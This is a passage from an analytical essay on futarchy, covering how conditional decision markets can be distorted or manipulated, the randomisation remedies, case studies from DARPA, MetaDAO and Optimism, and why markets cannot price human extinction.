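Other defenders of futarchy argue that the distortion shrinks as an option gets close to adoption. They imagine a market on cancer treatments in which one option is to amputate the patient's left leg. Medical tests have a 1 percent chance of showing that this is the best treatment. As long as nobody expects doctors to choose amputation without that result, traders risk little by buying its contracts, and the price can be absurdly high. But if a trader's purchase would push amputation into first place before the tests, she would be betting on an operation that would probably not help, so she ought to sell. On this view, the prices of hopeless options may be unreliable, but the market would still choose the best option.

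That argument works if no more information can arrive before the decision. It fails under the daily draw, where coin B already leads at 74 cents. Traders can't expect to profit by selling it for less, because the truth may still come out before the markets close. Prices are most reliable just before the decision, which gives traders a reason to wait until then to trade.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

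Dynomight also proved that changing the payments cannot solve the problem on its own. A trader pays x for a contract, y is the final market price, and z is the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If y is below a fixed threshold c, the organiser doesn't flip the coin and returns x. Otherwise, the organiser flips the coin and pays f(x, y, z), where f can be any function. According to the theorem, no choice of f will always lead traders to bid their true estimate of z, meaning the chance of heads if the organiser flipped the coin regardless of the market price.

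Suppose two traders both think the price has a 50 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and that the coin would land heads 70 percent of the time if it did. They disagree about the cases where the price stays below the threshold. One thinks the coin would land heads in 40 percent of them, and the other thinks 10 percent. Their overall estimates of heads are therefore 55 percent and 40 percent. But the organiser refunds them whenever the price stays below the threshold, so any contract is worth the same to both. They will make the same bid, which cannot match both estimates.

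The theorem is about whether one trader's bid reveals an overall estimate. A government only needs to rank its options correctly, so the theorem does not show that futarchy would choose badly. The theorem also depends on the organiser never flipping a coin whose price is too low. Dynomight accepts that occasional random flips would avoid the problem, and thinks conditional markets are worth having even without them, as long as people treat the prices as cautiously as they would any observational study.

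Hanson had already given a different reply in a post about which kind of probability traders would use. In a passage quoted in the comments on Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine that the traders and the decision-maker have the same information and the same decision theory. They would then agree about what each choice would lead to. He also argues that decision-makers should use the estimates that win bets. One of the critics he was answering objected that even a trader who cares only about causes must price contracts by P(A|B), because that is how the contracts pay.

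The critic is right about how contracts pay. But if Hanson's assumption holds, the difference between a conditional price and a policy's effect hardly matters, because traders learn nothing new from a decision by someone who knows no more than they do. How much the difference matters in practice depends on how often the assumption holds. The critic allowed that if Disney committed to deciding whether to sue Apple purely by a market price, the price might well show the effect of suing. But Apple, which might want to use the same market to estimate its legal risk, can't make Disney commit to anything.

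Another commenter imagined an enemy of Elon Musk taking over Tesla, firing him and damaging the company. Hanson answered that people could bet on whether the board approves Musk's dismissal, since the board controls that decision. The commenter replied that a corporate raider might replace the board too.

### Could a market create its own bias?

Some critics argue that futarchy would create this bias by itself, even if nobody had inside information and prices made every decision. They imagine a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe such a waste would be approved only when traders are confident, approval becomes a sign of good times. They will then pay more for welfare contracts that take effect only if the bull is approved. Similarly, the market could reject a useful bailout because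 approving it would suggest a crisis was coming.

Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 0.80 in good times and 0.30 in bad times, and the bull reduces it by 0.02. Suppose also that the market approves the bull in 60 percent of good times and 40 percent of bad times. The chance of good times is then 60 percent if the market approves the bull and 40 percent if it rejects it. Expected welfare is 0.58 given approval and 0.50 given rejection, so the bull seems to raise welfare by 0.08.

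The arithmetic is correct, but the critics assume that approval is more likely in good times, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that bases approval on prices. If the prices were 0.58 and 0.50 in good and bad times alike, the market would always approve the bull. Approval would then no longer be a sign of good times, and the price with the bull would fall to 0.53. If prices instead differed between good and bad times, traders could tell from the prices which it was. In good times they would then value welfare at 0.78 with the bull and 0.80 without it, and the market would reject the bull.

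A weaker version of the objection still holds. Once the bull seems certain to pass, traders expect refunds on contracts that depend on its rejection, so nobody loses money by leaving their price at 0.50. These contracts would be worth 0.55 if the market rejected the bull. A trader could profit by buying enough of them to reverse the decision, but she might need a lot of money, and others might think she was buying because she knew bad times were coming. A separate market on national welfare, not conditional on any policy, would reduce this problem because people could bet there on good or bad times and everyone else could see the price.

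The critics' best evidence comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s ran internal markets on whether customers would like possible car features if the company tested them. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that the prices of less popular features were much too high. Employees may have assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. But Ford told the economists that customers never saw some of the features, and that it might have cancelled the bets on them. If it did cancel those bets, the prices were not necessarily wrong.

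### When lying pays

Traders can also profit by deliberately misleading the decision-maker. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that even a trader with no stake in the decision can profit this way. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power.

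The market gives solar power a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind power a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind and the exchange cancels the solar market, so she earns nothing for her only correction. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the exchange pays her for improving the solar forecast. Under the scoring rule in the example, she can expect 5/9 for her forecast, minus the 3/9 that the previous forecast would have earned, for a gain of 2/9. The company has then chosen a project with a 33 percent chance of success over one with a 40 percent chance.

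She loses no money by lying about wind, because the exchange cancels that market too. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the general point that trades in a cancelled market have no financial consequences for traders.

Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can give everyone a strict incentive to be honest if the decision-maker always chooses the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues proved that such an incentive requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. If two experts disagree only about an option that nobody will try, they both expect the same payment for any given forecast, so no payment rule can lead both to tell the truth. Dynomight's later theorem uses similar reasoning.

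Chen and colleagues also showed how to restore the incentive. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides each payment by the chance that the chosen option had. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. To prevent this, the assistant must give every question some chance of being marked, and give more weight to the ones she is less likely to pick.

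Suppose the energy company chooses the option with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other option 10 percent of the time. It multiplies payments by 1/0.9 when it chooses the first option and by 10 when it chooses the second. The trader's expected gains are then as follows.

| What the trader reports | Company always chooses the favourite | Company chooses the other option 10% of the time |
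|---|---|---|
| Her honest beliefs | 0 | 0.22 |
| That wind has no chance | 0.22 | −0.10 |

If she is honest, the company chooses solar one time in ten and pays her ten times as much, which gives her the same 2/9 on average. If she lies, she still expects 2/9 for her solar forecast. But the company sometimes chooses wind, and her false forecast costs her an average of 0.32 after scaling.

This honesty requires the company to choose the worse project sometimes, which lowers its chance of making a profit from 40 percent to 39.3 percent. It could easily accept that drop. But if the worse project would lose an extra $1 billion, a 10 percent chance of choosing it would cost $100 million on average. Reducing the chance to 0.1 percent would cut the average cost to $1 million, but payments would have to be multiplied by a thousand when the company chose that project.

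The guarantee is also limited to traders who have no stake in the decision and care only about the payment for their current forecast. Someone who plans to trade again could mislead others and then profit by correcting them. Brown and McCormick (2026) mention this work in *Carroll Mechanisms*, where they plan a new kind of market, but they still describe using markets to make real decisions as generally a hard problem.

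Chen and colleagues found that a decision-maker who needs only a recommendation can avoid choosing at random. The decision-maker can ask one expert which option is best and tie the expert's pay to the result, for example by offering a share of the profit, so that the expert has an incentive to recommend the best option. But someone has to choose the expert in advance, which removes much of the reason for using a market.

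### Deciding at random, occasionally

Random choices can also be kept separate from decisions based on the prices. In Dynomight's version, the organiser rolls a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the organiser refunds all bets and can do anything, including follow the prices. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss determines the decision. In the earlier example, traders could then infer nothing about hidden losses from a dismissal, and the prices would be $97 and $92.

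*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* proposes the same arrangement with a 0.1 percent chance that the bets count. EDT, or evidential decision theory, recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Traders will not do much research for a 0.1 percent chance at a $10,000 subsidy. The post suggests offering $10 million if the bets count, which costs $10,000 on average, and paying an insurer roughly $10,010 to cover it. One reader suggests running 1,000 markets and announcing that only one of them, chosen at random, will count. Traders could use the same money in all of them, and nobody would need insurance.

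The post also claims that real markets already work this way to some extent, because people sometimes act unpredictably. According to the post, when President Trump announced new tariffs, markets reacted only about a tenth as much as they would have if investors had expected the tariffs to last. Investors expected the government to respond to falling prices but weren't certain it would. The figure is hard to check. Unpredictable decisions are also not necessarily random. An unexpected tariff may be a sign that other unexpected policies are coming, just as a no-fly zone might reveal something about NATO's leaders.

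The critics who invented the bronze bull example argue that rare payments would make manipulation cheap. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two firms gets a government contract 1 percent of the time, and bets count only then. The rest of the time, officials choose the firm with the higher price in 80 percent of cases. A firm that keeps its own price higher wins the contract through officials' choices about 79 percent of the time. Its bets on itself count only when it wins the coin toss, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. It could therefore risk 158 times the value of the contract and still break even on average. Someone betting against it would have to tie up similar sums for a tiny chance of a profit.

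This calculation assumes that honest traders cannot afford bets large enough to compensate for how rarely those bets count. One proposed solution is a claim that pays $1 only if the coin toss happens and goes a particular way. If the chance of that is 0.5 percent, the claim should cost about half a cent, and traders could back their bets with these claims instead of cash. Manipulation might then cost about as much as in an ordinary market, if enough people sold the claims.

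The same critics say that no payment rule can both reveal what a policy would cause and let officials act on the answer. Chen and colleagues' result contradicts this for traders with no stake in the decision, but a firm competing for a contract has a stake. Organisations that let anyone submit proposals face a similar problem. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push up the price conditional on approval without creating matching value, and concludes that people must review proposals first.

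Hanson suggests randomly rejecting perhaps 5 percent of the changes that the market would otherwise accept, because randomly cancelling a good change usually does less harm than randomly making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though not of what happens with one. But most rejections could still be ordinary ones, based on price. If a proposal has a 50 percent chance of winning on price, it has a 50 percent chance of an ordinary rejection and only a 2.5 percent chance of a random one. If it has a 98 percent chance of winning, the figures are 2 percent and 4.9 percent, so most rejections are random. One reader of his post pointed out that in less certain cases, bets on what happens without the change would have to count only after a random rejection.

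The downside of randomizing is smallest when a bad choice does little harm. If Alexander read one in ten of the appeals priced below 25 percent, he would lose only some time. Bets on those appeals would be ten times as large, so being right about a poor appeal would earn as much, on average, as being right about a good one. A trader who normally risks $4 to win $1 would risk $40 to win $10.

No country would choose its president at random, but the result of a very close election is nearly random, so Hanson has suggested bets that count only if the vote is almost tied. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that a close result can have effects of its own, for example if one candidate disputes it and riots follow. For most policies, a government would have to create the randomness itself, which would be unreasonable if it could never reverse the policy.

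## What happened when organisations let markets decide?

The best-known official project to use markets on policy questions ended in 2003, before anyone had made a trade.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began work on the Policy Analysis Market in May 2001 with Net Exchange, a San Diego firm, and Hanson helped with the design. They planned for about 10,000 users to trade contracts on politics in several Middle Eastern countries, the welfare of the United States and special events. Users could also have combined events in one contract, for example to bet on unrest in one country if a neighbouring government fell.

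On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project at a press conference. Sample screens on its website listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan as possible bets. These examples filled less than 2 percent of two screens, but Wyden called the idea of a federal betting parlour on atrocities "ridiculous" and "grotesque". The Pentagon announced the project's cancellation within a day, and by the end of the week John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, had offered to resign.

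A few distasteful examples were enough to end the project, so the episode is evidence about the politics of such markets. It doesn't show how accurate they are, because nobody traded and there are no prices to compare with intelligence analysts' forecasts. The market would also only have advised officials. A different design might have survived. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls that the project's defenders insisted forecasting needed real money, and says his own experiment disproved this. With play money, nobody could have made money by betting on an attack and then carrying it out. Net Exchange planned to reopen the market in 2004 without contracts on violence, but that would have excluded many of the events a defence department most wants to foresee.

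Companies could experiment without asking Congress, but their markets have also been mostly advisory. At Hewlett-Packard and Ford, employees' trades produced forecasts and managers made the decisions. Blockchains made binding markets much easier to set up, because a program can hold an organisation's money and pay it out as soon as market prices determine the outcome.

### Two prices for one token

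MetaDAO opened on the Solana blockchain in November 2023 and runs decision markets for itself and other DAOs. Each DAO has a token that trades much like a company share, and the goal is always to raise the token's price. Alea Research points out that this settles the "vote on values" half of futarchy in advance and leaves only the betting.

When someone makes a proposal, two conditional markets in the token typically open for three days, one for the proposal passing and one for it failing. The proposal passes if the average pass price exceeds the average fail price by a margin the DAO sets. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* uses 3 percent in its example, so with a fail price of $1.00, the pass price would have to exceed $1.03.

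If the proposal passes, a pass token becomes an ordinary token that its owner can keep or sell, so the bets settle within days and nobody has to publish a welfare figure. But their payoff depends on what other traders think the token is worth, which may have little to do with what the organisation later achieves.

By about March 2025, MetaDAO had handled 62 decisions for nine DAOs, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025). From May 2024, when MetaDAO launched a new version of its software, there were an average of 246 trades per decision, worth about $219 each, or $54,000 per decision. The total has since reached at least 96 proposals from 14 organisations. Trading volume rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*.

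Most of these markets were thin, but ordinary DAO voting can depend on even fewer people. In most DAOs, token holders vote directly or delegate their votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined 52 DAOs and found that the largest delegate typically controlled about 42 percent of the delegated votes and the top ten about 98 percent. A market at least lets an outsider who disagrees with those ten delegates trade on that disagreement.

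### Four disputes

MetaDAO's founders told Solana Compass, for *The Rise of MetaDAO*, that Ben Hawkins had proposed buying $50,000 of MetaDAO's own token, META, at below the market price. They said he spent $250,000 trying to move the markets in his favour, much of it on pass tokens, but other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. Hanson and Oprea expect manipulation to end this way, but this is only one case, and the founders have a commercial interest in how it is told.

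Traders also turned down two venture capital firms that wanted to buy $6 million of new META tokens. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the firms would have paid 30 to 40 percent less than the market price. This was one of the easiest questions to put to such a market, because selling new tokens at a discount plainly costs existing holders money. In October 2025, traders did approve a plan to sell up to 2 million tokens and promptly disclose each sale to the public, and it raised $10 million.

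Ranger Finance, a trading platform, raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026 by selling tokens at $0.80, and the price soon fell below that. Within three days of the sale, investors were proposing that Ranger spend $2 million buying tokens back, according to SolanaFloor's *$RNGR Buyback Proposal Sparks Debate on Ownership Coins*. On 3 March, holders who accused the team of misstating its 2025 revenue proposed liquidating the treasury. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million went back to token holders.

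Ranger closed in May. Its co-founder Barrett Williams admitted that "people went unpaid". SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that he blamed the liquidation, late funding and the hacking of a platform Ranger relied on. In SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets*, supporters of the liquidation said that investors had received exactly the protection they were promised. Opponents said that impatient, ill-informed traders had killed a young company and would scare off others.

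Nobody can tell what Ranger would have become with the money. But traders were betting only on whether handing out the cash would raise the token's price, which is a narrower question than the one people were arguing about. If a token trades for less than its share of the cash in the treasury, handing out the cash raises its value, so traders should approve. The token's price doesn't reflect the losses of staff and suppliers who were counting on that cash. When a company fails, the law usually puts such people ahead of shareholders, but a rule based on the token price gives them no priority.

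The last dispute concerned ZKFG, the original token of Zinc, a Solana application that later issued a second one. In June 2026, Zinc's founder and a group that held about 65 percent of the ZKFG in circulation proposed buying out everyone else at $0.15 a token. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026) reports that this was the third attempt. Traders approved the first, but nobody carried it out because it set no money aside, was unclear about intellectual property and contained invalid instructions for the blockchain. Zinc opposed the second, and Solana Compass' *ZINC Blocks MetaDAO Buyout Proposal as Governance Dispute Heads to Private Talks* reports that the two sides then began negotiating in private. Traders approved the resulting deal on 20 June, with a pass price of $0.1614 and a fail price of $0.1545.

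Those prices are odd, because a token that its owner can soon exchange for $0.15 should not sell for $0.1614. Some buyers may have thought the deal would collapse after passing, or hoped for more than the offer. Someone may also have been holding the pass price up. Traders exchanged $647,450 in these markets, more than the whole buyout would pay out, but the prices don't show which explanation is right.

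One holder, Malisha Stanojevic, argued that ZKFG would be worth at least $2.15 if Zinc had handed over the revenue it owed. Critics quoted in SolanaFloor's *New ZINC Proposal Promises Buyout and Airdrop to Early Supporters* replied that he was upset about a failed bet on a better offer. The fail price could not settle this dispute, because a price only reflects whether traders expect a founder to pay, whereas a court could order the payment. If traders expected Zinc to keep the revenue, ZKFG would be cheap without the buyout, however unfair that was.

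MetaDAO has had a poor 2026. DefiLlama's *MetaDAO (META) Price* shows revenue falling from $1.82 million in the last quarter of 2025 to between $377,000 and $556,000 in each of the next three quarters. The META token peaked at $10.84 in October 2025 and has fallen to $1.93, losing more than half its value in the past month. These figures don't show that the decisions were bad, because revenue depends on how many new tokens launch and how much people trade them, and the conditional markets earned only $170 in fees in the third quarter of 2026. Others still find the model worth copying. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* describes Umia, a start-up that is taking it to Ethereum.

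### Buying a majority of the price

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum research forum, describes five ways to get a bad proposal through markets like MetaDAO's. One resembles what Hawkins tried, but with a much larger prize.

Suppose a DAO's token is worth $1.00, and proposals pass if the pass price is at least 2 percent above the fail price. A consultant proposes that the DAO pay her company $1 million for advice it doesn't need. Sceptics calculate that the payment would reduce the token's value to $0.98. The consultant then offers to buy any number of pass tokens at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 on each. If other traders sell her 10 million tokens and the proposal passes, she loses $400,000 on the tokens but collects $1 million, leaving her $600,000 better off. They would have to sell her 25 million tokens to eliminate her profit. If the proposal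 fails, she gets her money back and loses only the cost of filing it.

Other traders should be glad to sell a token worth $0.98 for $1.02. But in the simplest version of these markets, only people who own the token can sell it, and many own it because they think it is worth far more than its current price. Someone who expects it to reach $2 won't sell it for $1.02 just because a million dollars would be wasted.

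The consultant needs $10.2 million to buy 10 million tokens at $1.02 each, but she would need much less in a thin market. If sceptics sold her only $54,000 worth of tokens, the average amount traded per decision in Galaxy's figures, she would lose about $2,100.

The post proposes a defence against each of the five methods:

| What the proposer does | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Buys pass tokens until the price clears the margin | Let people who own no tokens bet against the proposal |
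| Promises useful work, but does it only if propping up the price would cost more | Make the promise enforceable, and reject terms that leave the work optional |
| Files before an important fact comes out, so that the proposal passes mainly when the news is good | Make some decisions at random, and let bets count only then |
| Keeps the details vague, so that sceptics are afraid to bet | Reject vague proposals before trading starts |
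| Threatens to harm the organisation if the proposal fails | Reject or fine anyone who makes a threat |

Most of these defences need a person to judge what a proposal really means, so the post calls for a gatekeeper. It acknowledges that reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block everyone else's. MetaDAO already has something similar. According to a disclosure filing published by Blockworks, any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals, although the filing describes this as a fallback for when proposals cannot otherwise go ahead.

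One reader replied that the consultant's scheme would be harder than it looks, because approval would show that the organisation can be robbed. The reader holds tokens in Kleros, an online arbitration service, and remembered a proposal there that would have cost 1 or 2 percent of the token's value. If it had passed, the reader would have expected more like it and sold at a discount of 5 to 10 percent. If the consultant's opponents reasoned this way and valued pass tokens at $0.90, she would overpay by $0.12 on each, or $1.2 million for 10 million tokens, which is more than she stood to gain. The reply was that a holder who is optimistic enough will keep the token even after marking it down by 10 percent. The post gives only hypothetical numbers, so it doesn't show how many holders are that optimistic.

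### Forecasters against a committee

In 2025, Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, ran a trial in which a group of forecasters and a human committee chose from the same list of projects, a comparison that MetaDAO's markets lack. The committee was Optimism's Grants Council, which normally decides which projects get money to help the network grow. Each group picked five of the 22 projects, and each chosen project received 100,000 OP, Optimism's token.

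Optimism asked the forecasters how much each project's "total value locked", the dollar value of its users' deposits, would increase if it received a grant. They bet with play money, buying UP tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. People with a record in Optimism's governance received more play money, and the best forecasters could win real OP. Anyone could join, which attracted fake accounts. The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades. Nearly nine in ten of them had never taken part in Optimism's governance before.

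These were the forecasters' five choices, as listed in Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*:

| Project | Predicted rise over 84 days | Council's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2nd |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3rd |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6th |
| Avantis | $44 million | Outside the top ten |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Outside the top ten |

The predictions added up to about $239 million, but the actual rise was about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the forecasters' favourite, stayed at zero. Some forecasters seem to have thought that deposits of a token Rocket Pool issues would count, but only deposits in Rocket Pool itself did. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated bets because nobody could lose anything, and that some people bet to win grants for particular projects.

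Exaggeration would matter less if it affected every project equally, because choosing five projects requires only a ranking. The forecasters' five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five, and included the two best performers as well as the worst. Nearly all of the lead came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. Because the two lists differed by only three projects, a single point in the council's scoring would have changed the result. The forecasters' cut-off was just as close, since a sixth project, Silo, tied with their fifth choice at a predicted $41.2 million.

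The council's side disputed the comparison. One participant objected that the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, and that random selection would have been a fairer benchmark. Optimism answered that the council was free to collect its usual applications. A critic writing in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* argued that Beets had scored badly with the council because it used its OP inefficiently, and that growth in deposits didn't make the grant a good one.

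That criticism points to a flaw that perfect forecasts would not have fixed. The contest had no second market on how much each project would grow without a grant. Suppose one project would grow by $50 million without a grant and $51 million with one, while another would grow by $10 million with a grant and not at all without one. The contest would fund the first, although the grant would add only $1 million there and would add $10 million at the second. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* treats the effect of the grants as a separate question from which projects grew. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a crowd can match a committee at picking projects that will grow, and almost no evidence about how to spend a grant budget.

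### From a token to a country

Optimism's contest is a closer model for a state than MetaDAO, even though its markets decided less. A country has no token price to maximise, so its legislators would have to choose a measure, as Optimism did. Optimism's measure rose and fell with the dollar value of users' deposits. Forecasters misunderstood what counted towards it, and a measure of national welfare would cover far more.

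Token holders can also leave, as Ranger's investors did when they took their share of the cash, but citizens cannot liquidate their country, and most cannot easily move to another. People who chose to buy a speculative token can fairly bear the consequences of a bad decision. A state would impose those consequences on people who never agreed to the risk, much as Ranger's unpaid staff had no say in the liquidation.

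Some of the attacks would be harder to carry out against a state. In Hanson's design, anyone can buy a set of contracts from the bank and bet against a bill, so opponents wouldn't depend on reluctant token holders. But a firm seeking a $10 billion contract could spend far more than the consultant could to move the price, and its opponents would need enough money to counter its trades.

Threats would work similarly. In the forum post's example, a firm asks a DAO for $500,000 for a service worth $100,000, which would lower the token's price from $1.00 to $0.99. The firm also threatens to withdraw its support if the proposal fails, which would lower the price to $0.965. The proposal needs a pass price only 2 percent above that, or about $0.984, so it passes at $0.99. A large employer could likewise threaten to close its factories unless a country gave it a subsidy. Governments already face such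 demands and sometimes give in, but a minister can refuse one to discourage the next. Traders comparing welfare with and without this particular subsidy would put a higher price on paying it. A constitution could forbid such payments, but judges would then have to decide which subsidies were a response to a threat.

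## Why can a market not pay out on extinction?

When Ranger failed, its investors were still there to divide up the remaining money. A bet on human extinction would leave nobody to collect.

Suppose an exchange offers a contract on whether humanity will be extinct by the end of 2035. A "yes" share pays $1 if it is, and a "no" share pays $1 if it isn't. The "yes" share is worthless either way, because it pays nothing if humanity survives, and nobody is left to collect or spend the $1 if humanity dies out. A trader who puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent therefore has no more reason to buy it than one who puts it at one in a million. Both should want the "no" share at any price comfortably below $1, since it pays in every future where they could spend the money. As a result, the price of "yes" stays near zero whatever traders believe. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal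 with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi have no markets on extinction.

The price of a bet on extinction would probably not be exactly zero, because betting against it ties up money. In 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. "Yes" traded at about 3 cents, and winning $29,000 on "no" meant putting up $971,000 and waiting until the end of the year, according to Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*. One Polymarket trader theorized that people bought "yes" hoping to resell it once those betting "no" got tired of waiting. Traders bet $3.3 million on the question, and "no" earned an annual 5.5 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

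The price of an unlikely outcome can rise above its real probability when traders want their cash for something else. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* reports that in June of an election year, Polymarket prices implied a 6.5 percent chance that Democrats would win Kentucky, when the real chance was closer to 1 percent. An extinction contract could trade at 3 or 6 cents for the same reason, and that price would not be evidence about extinction.

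### Prices that assume survival

Hanson points out that any betting market, even one that doesn't mention extinction, gives estimates that are conditional on the market continuing to work and pay its bets. The rules of one play-money market, Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, make this condition explicit by cancelling all bets if humanity is extinct. Other markets have the same rule in effect, even if it is unwritten.

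Under futarchy, this condition could get people killed. Suppose that under the status quo, national welfare will be 0.50 if humanity survives, and the chance of extinction is 1 percent. A proposed policy would raise welfare to 0.52 but the chance of extinction to 10 percent.

As before, traders exchange the contract "pays $W if N" for some fraction of the contract "pays $1 if N", where W is welfare and N is adopting the policy. Both contracts pay only if the policy passes and humanity survives. If the policy has probability p of passing, and humanity then has a 0.90 chance of surviving, the second contract is worth p × 0.90. The first is worth p × 0.90 × 0.52, where 0.52 is expected welfare if humanity survives. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.52, because the chance of survival cancels out, just as the chance of passing does.

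| | Status quo | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare if humanity survives | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 10% |
| Market's estimate of welfare | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Expected welfare, counting extinction as zero | 0.495 | 0.468 |

The market compares 0.52 with 0.50 and approves the policy, although expected welfare falls from 0.495 to 0.468. On these figures, the policy is worth having only if it keeps the chance of extinction below about 4.8 percent. But the market would approve it even at 99 percent, because the price would still be 0.52. If the risky policy were already law, the market would also reject a bill to repeal it because survivors would be slightly poorer, even though repeal would cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent.

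This can happen even if traders are intelligent and care about other people. Someone who cared more about humanity than about profit could try to stop the policy by selling welfare contracts until their price fell below 0.50. But she would lose money on average in the futures where the policy passed and anyone was left to pay her, and other traders would gladly buy from her. Hanson's veto would not help, because contracts in the veto market also pay only survivors.

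Hanson says a country might prefer to ignore the bias if it were low enough. That seems right for most policies. If a reform of school funding raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, prices would overstate its benefit by about 0.0000005, which is too little to matter. The error is serious only for a few policies, which might include some on nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens or advanced AI. But no one could tell from prices which policies those were, so someone would have to identify them by other means. Hanson suggests correcting the bias by including in a country's welfare measure estimates of the dangers it has avoided so far. Those estimates would also have to come from a source other than these prices.

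### Money, courts and missing records

Contracts can fail to pay properly even in futures where people survive, for example because money may lose its value. Joshua Fox, who writes about AI, once bet Hanson the future value of $3,000 in stock-index funds on whether the first kind of artificial general intelligence to dominate would be based on copies of human brains or on other software. They agreed to cancel the bet if its terms made little sense by then. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox warns that in extreme futures the bettors and the currency "may be missing or altered beyond recognition". He includes good futures, because savings might mean nothing in an extreme utopia.

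Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening, and traders think a dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to them afterwards. A share that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is worth 0.20 × 0.25, or $0.05, to them now, while a share that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth $0.80. Because the two prices must add up to $1, the first share would trade at 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6 cents, even though everyone agreed that the chance was 20 percent.

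Traders may not even agree on what a payout would be worth. An Australian reader of the LessWrong post wrote that he expects his government to keep working after a nuclear war better than nearly any other. That should make contracts on nuclear war attractive to him, but he hesitates to buy them because they pay in US dollars.

Even if holders survive and money still has value, there may be nobody to enforce the contract. A reader of *Refuge Markets*, a post by Hanson about betting on catastrophes, expected that in a severe enough crisis, those in power would confiscate whatever was valuable, and that judges might have other priorities. The exchange might be gone too. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* could resolve YES with up to 95 percent of people alive to collect, but a commenter there, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction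 from AI is highly likely, wrote that in most such cases AI kills everyone. On that view, traders are betting only on the unlikely case in which half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle its bets.

Suppose AI has an 8 percent chance of killing everyone, and a 2 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity while leaving exchanges intact. The total chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is 10 percent, but traders would price a contract paying $1 on that outcome at about 2 cents, because they would count only the 92 percent of cases in which anyone gets paid. A reader raised the same objection after *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposed putting $1 million behind each of 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, replying that a price on the loss of a tenth of the world's population would leave out by far the most likely cause. This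 is a good reason not to read such a price as the total risk, but a weaker objection to questions about smaller disasters that the exchange would almost certainly survive, such as a cyberattack costing $1 billion.

An exchange can also withdraw a contract that it could still pay out on. Polymarket had a market on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2026, and a single detonation would leave nearly all its customers alive. It removed the market in March after a backlash, when at least $650,000 had already been traded, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026). Critics objected that people with secret military information could profit.

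Even a guaranteed payment would not fix the gap in what traders know, because an event that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. In 2010 a group of astronomers and philosophers, including Nick Bostrom, named this gap the "anthropic shadow". If a large enough asteroid had ever hit the Earth, people would not be here to count it, so the known history of asteroid strikes may make them look rarer than they are. This argument is still disputed, partly because humanity's long survival might itself be evidence that the risk is low.

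A market's record would have the same gap. If 1,000 planets each had a market that put the chance of extinction this century at 1 percent when it was really 30 percent, about 700 planets would still have people on them a century later. On each of those, the market would seem to have been right.

### Who loses money by being wrong?

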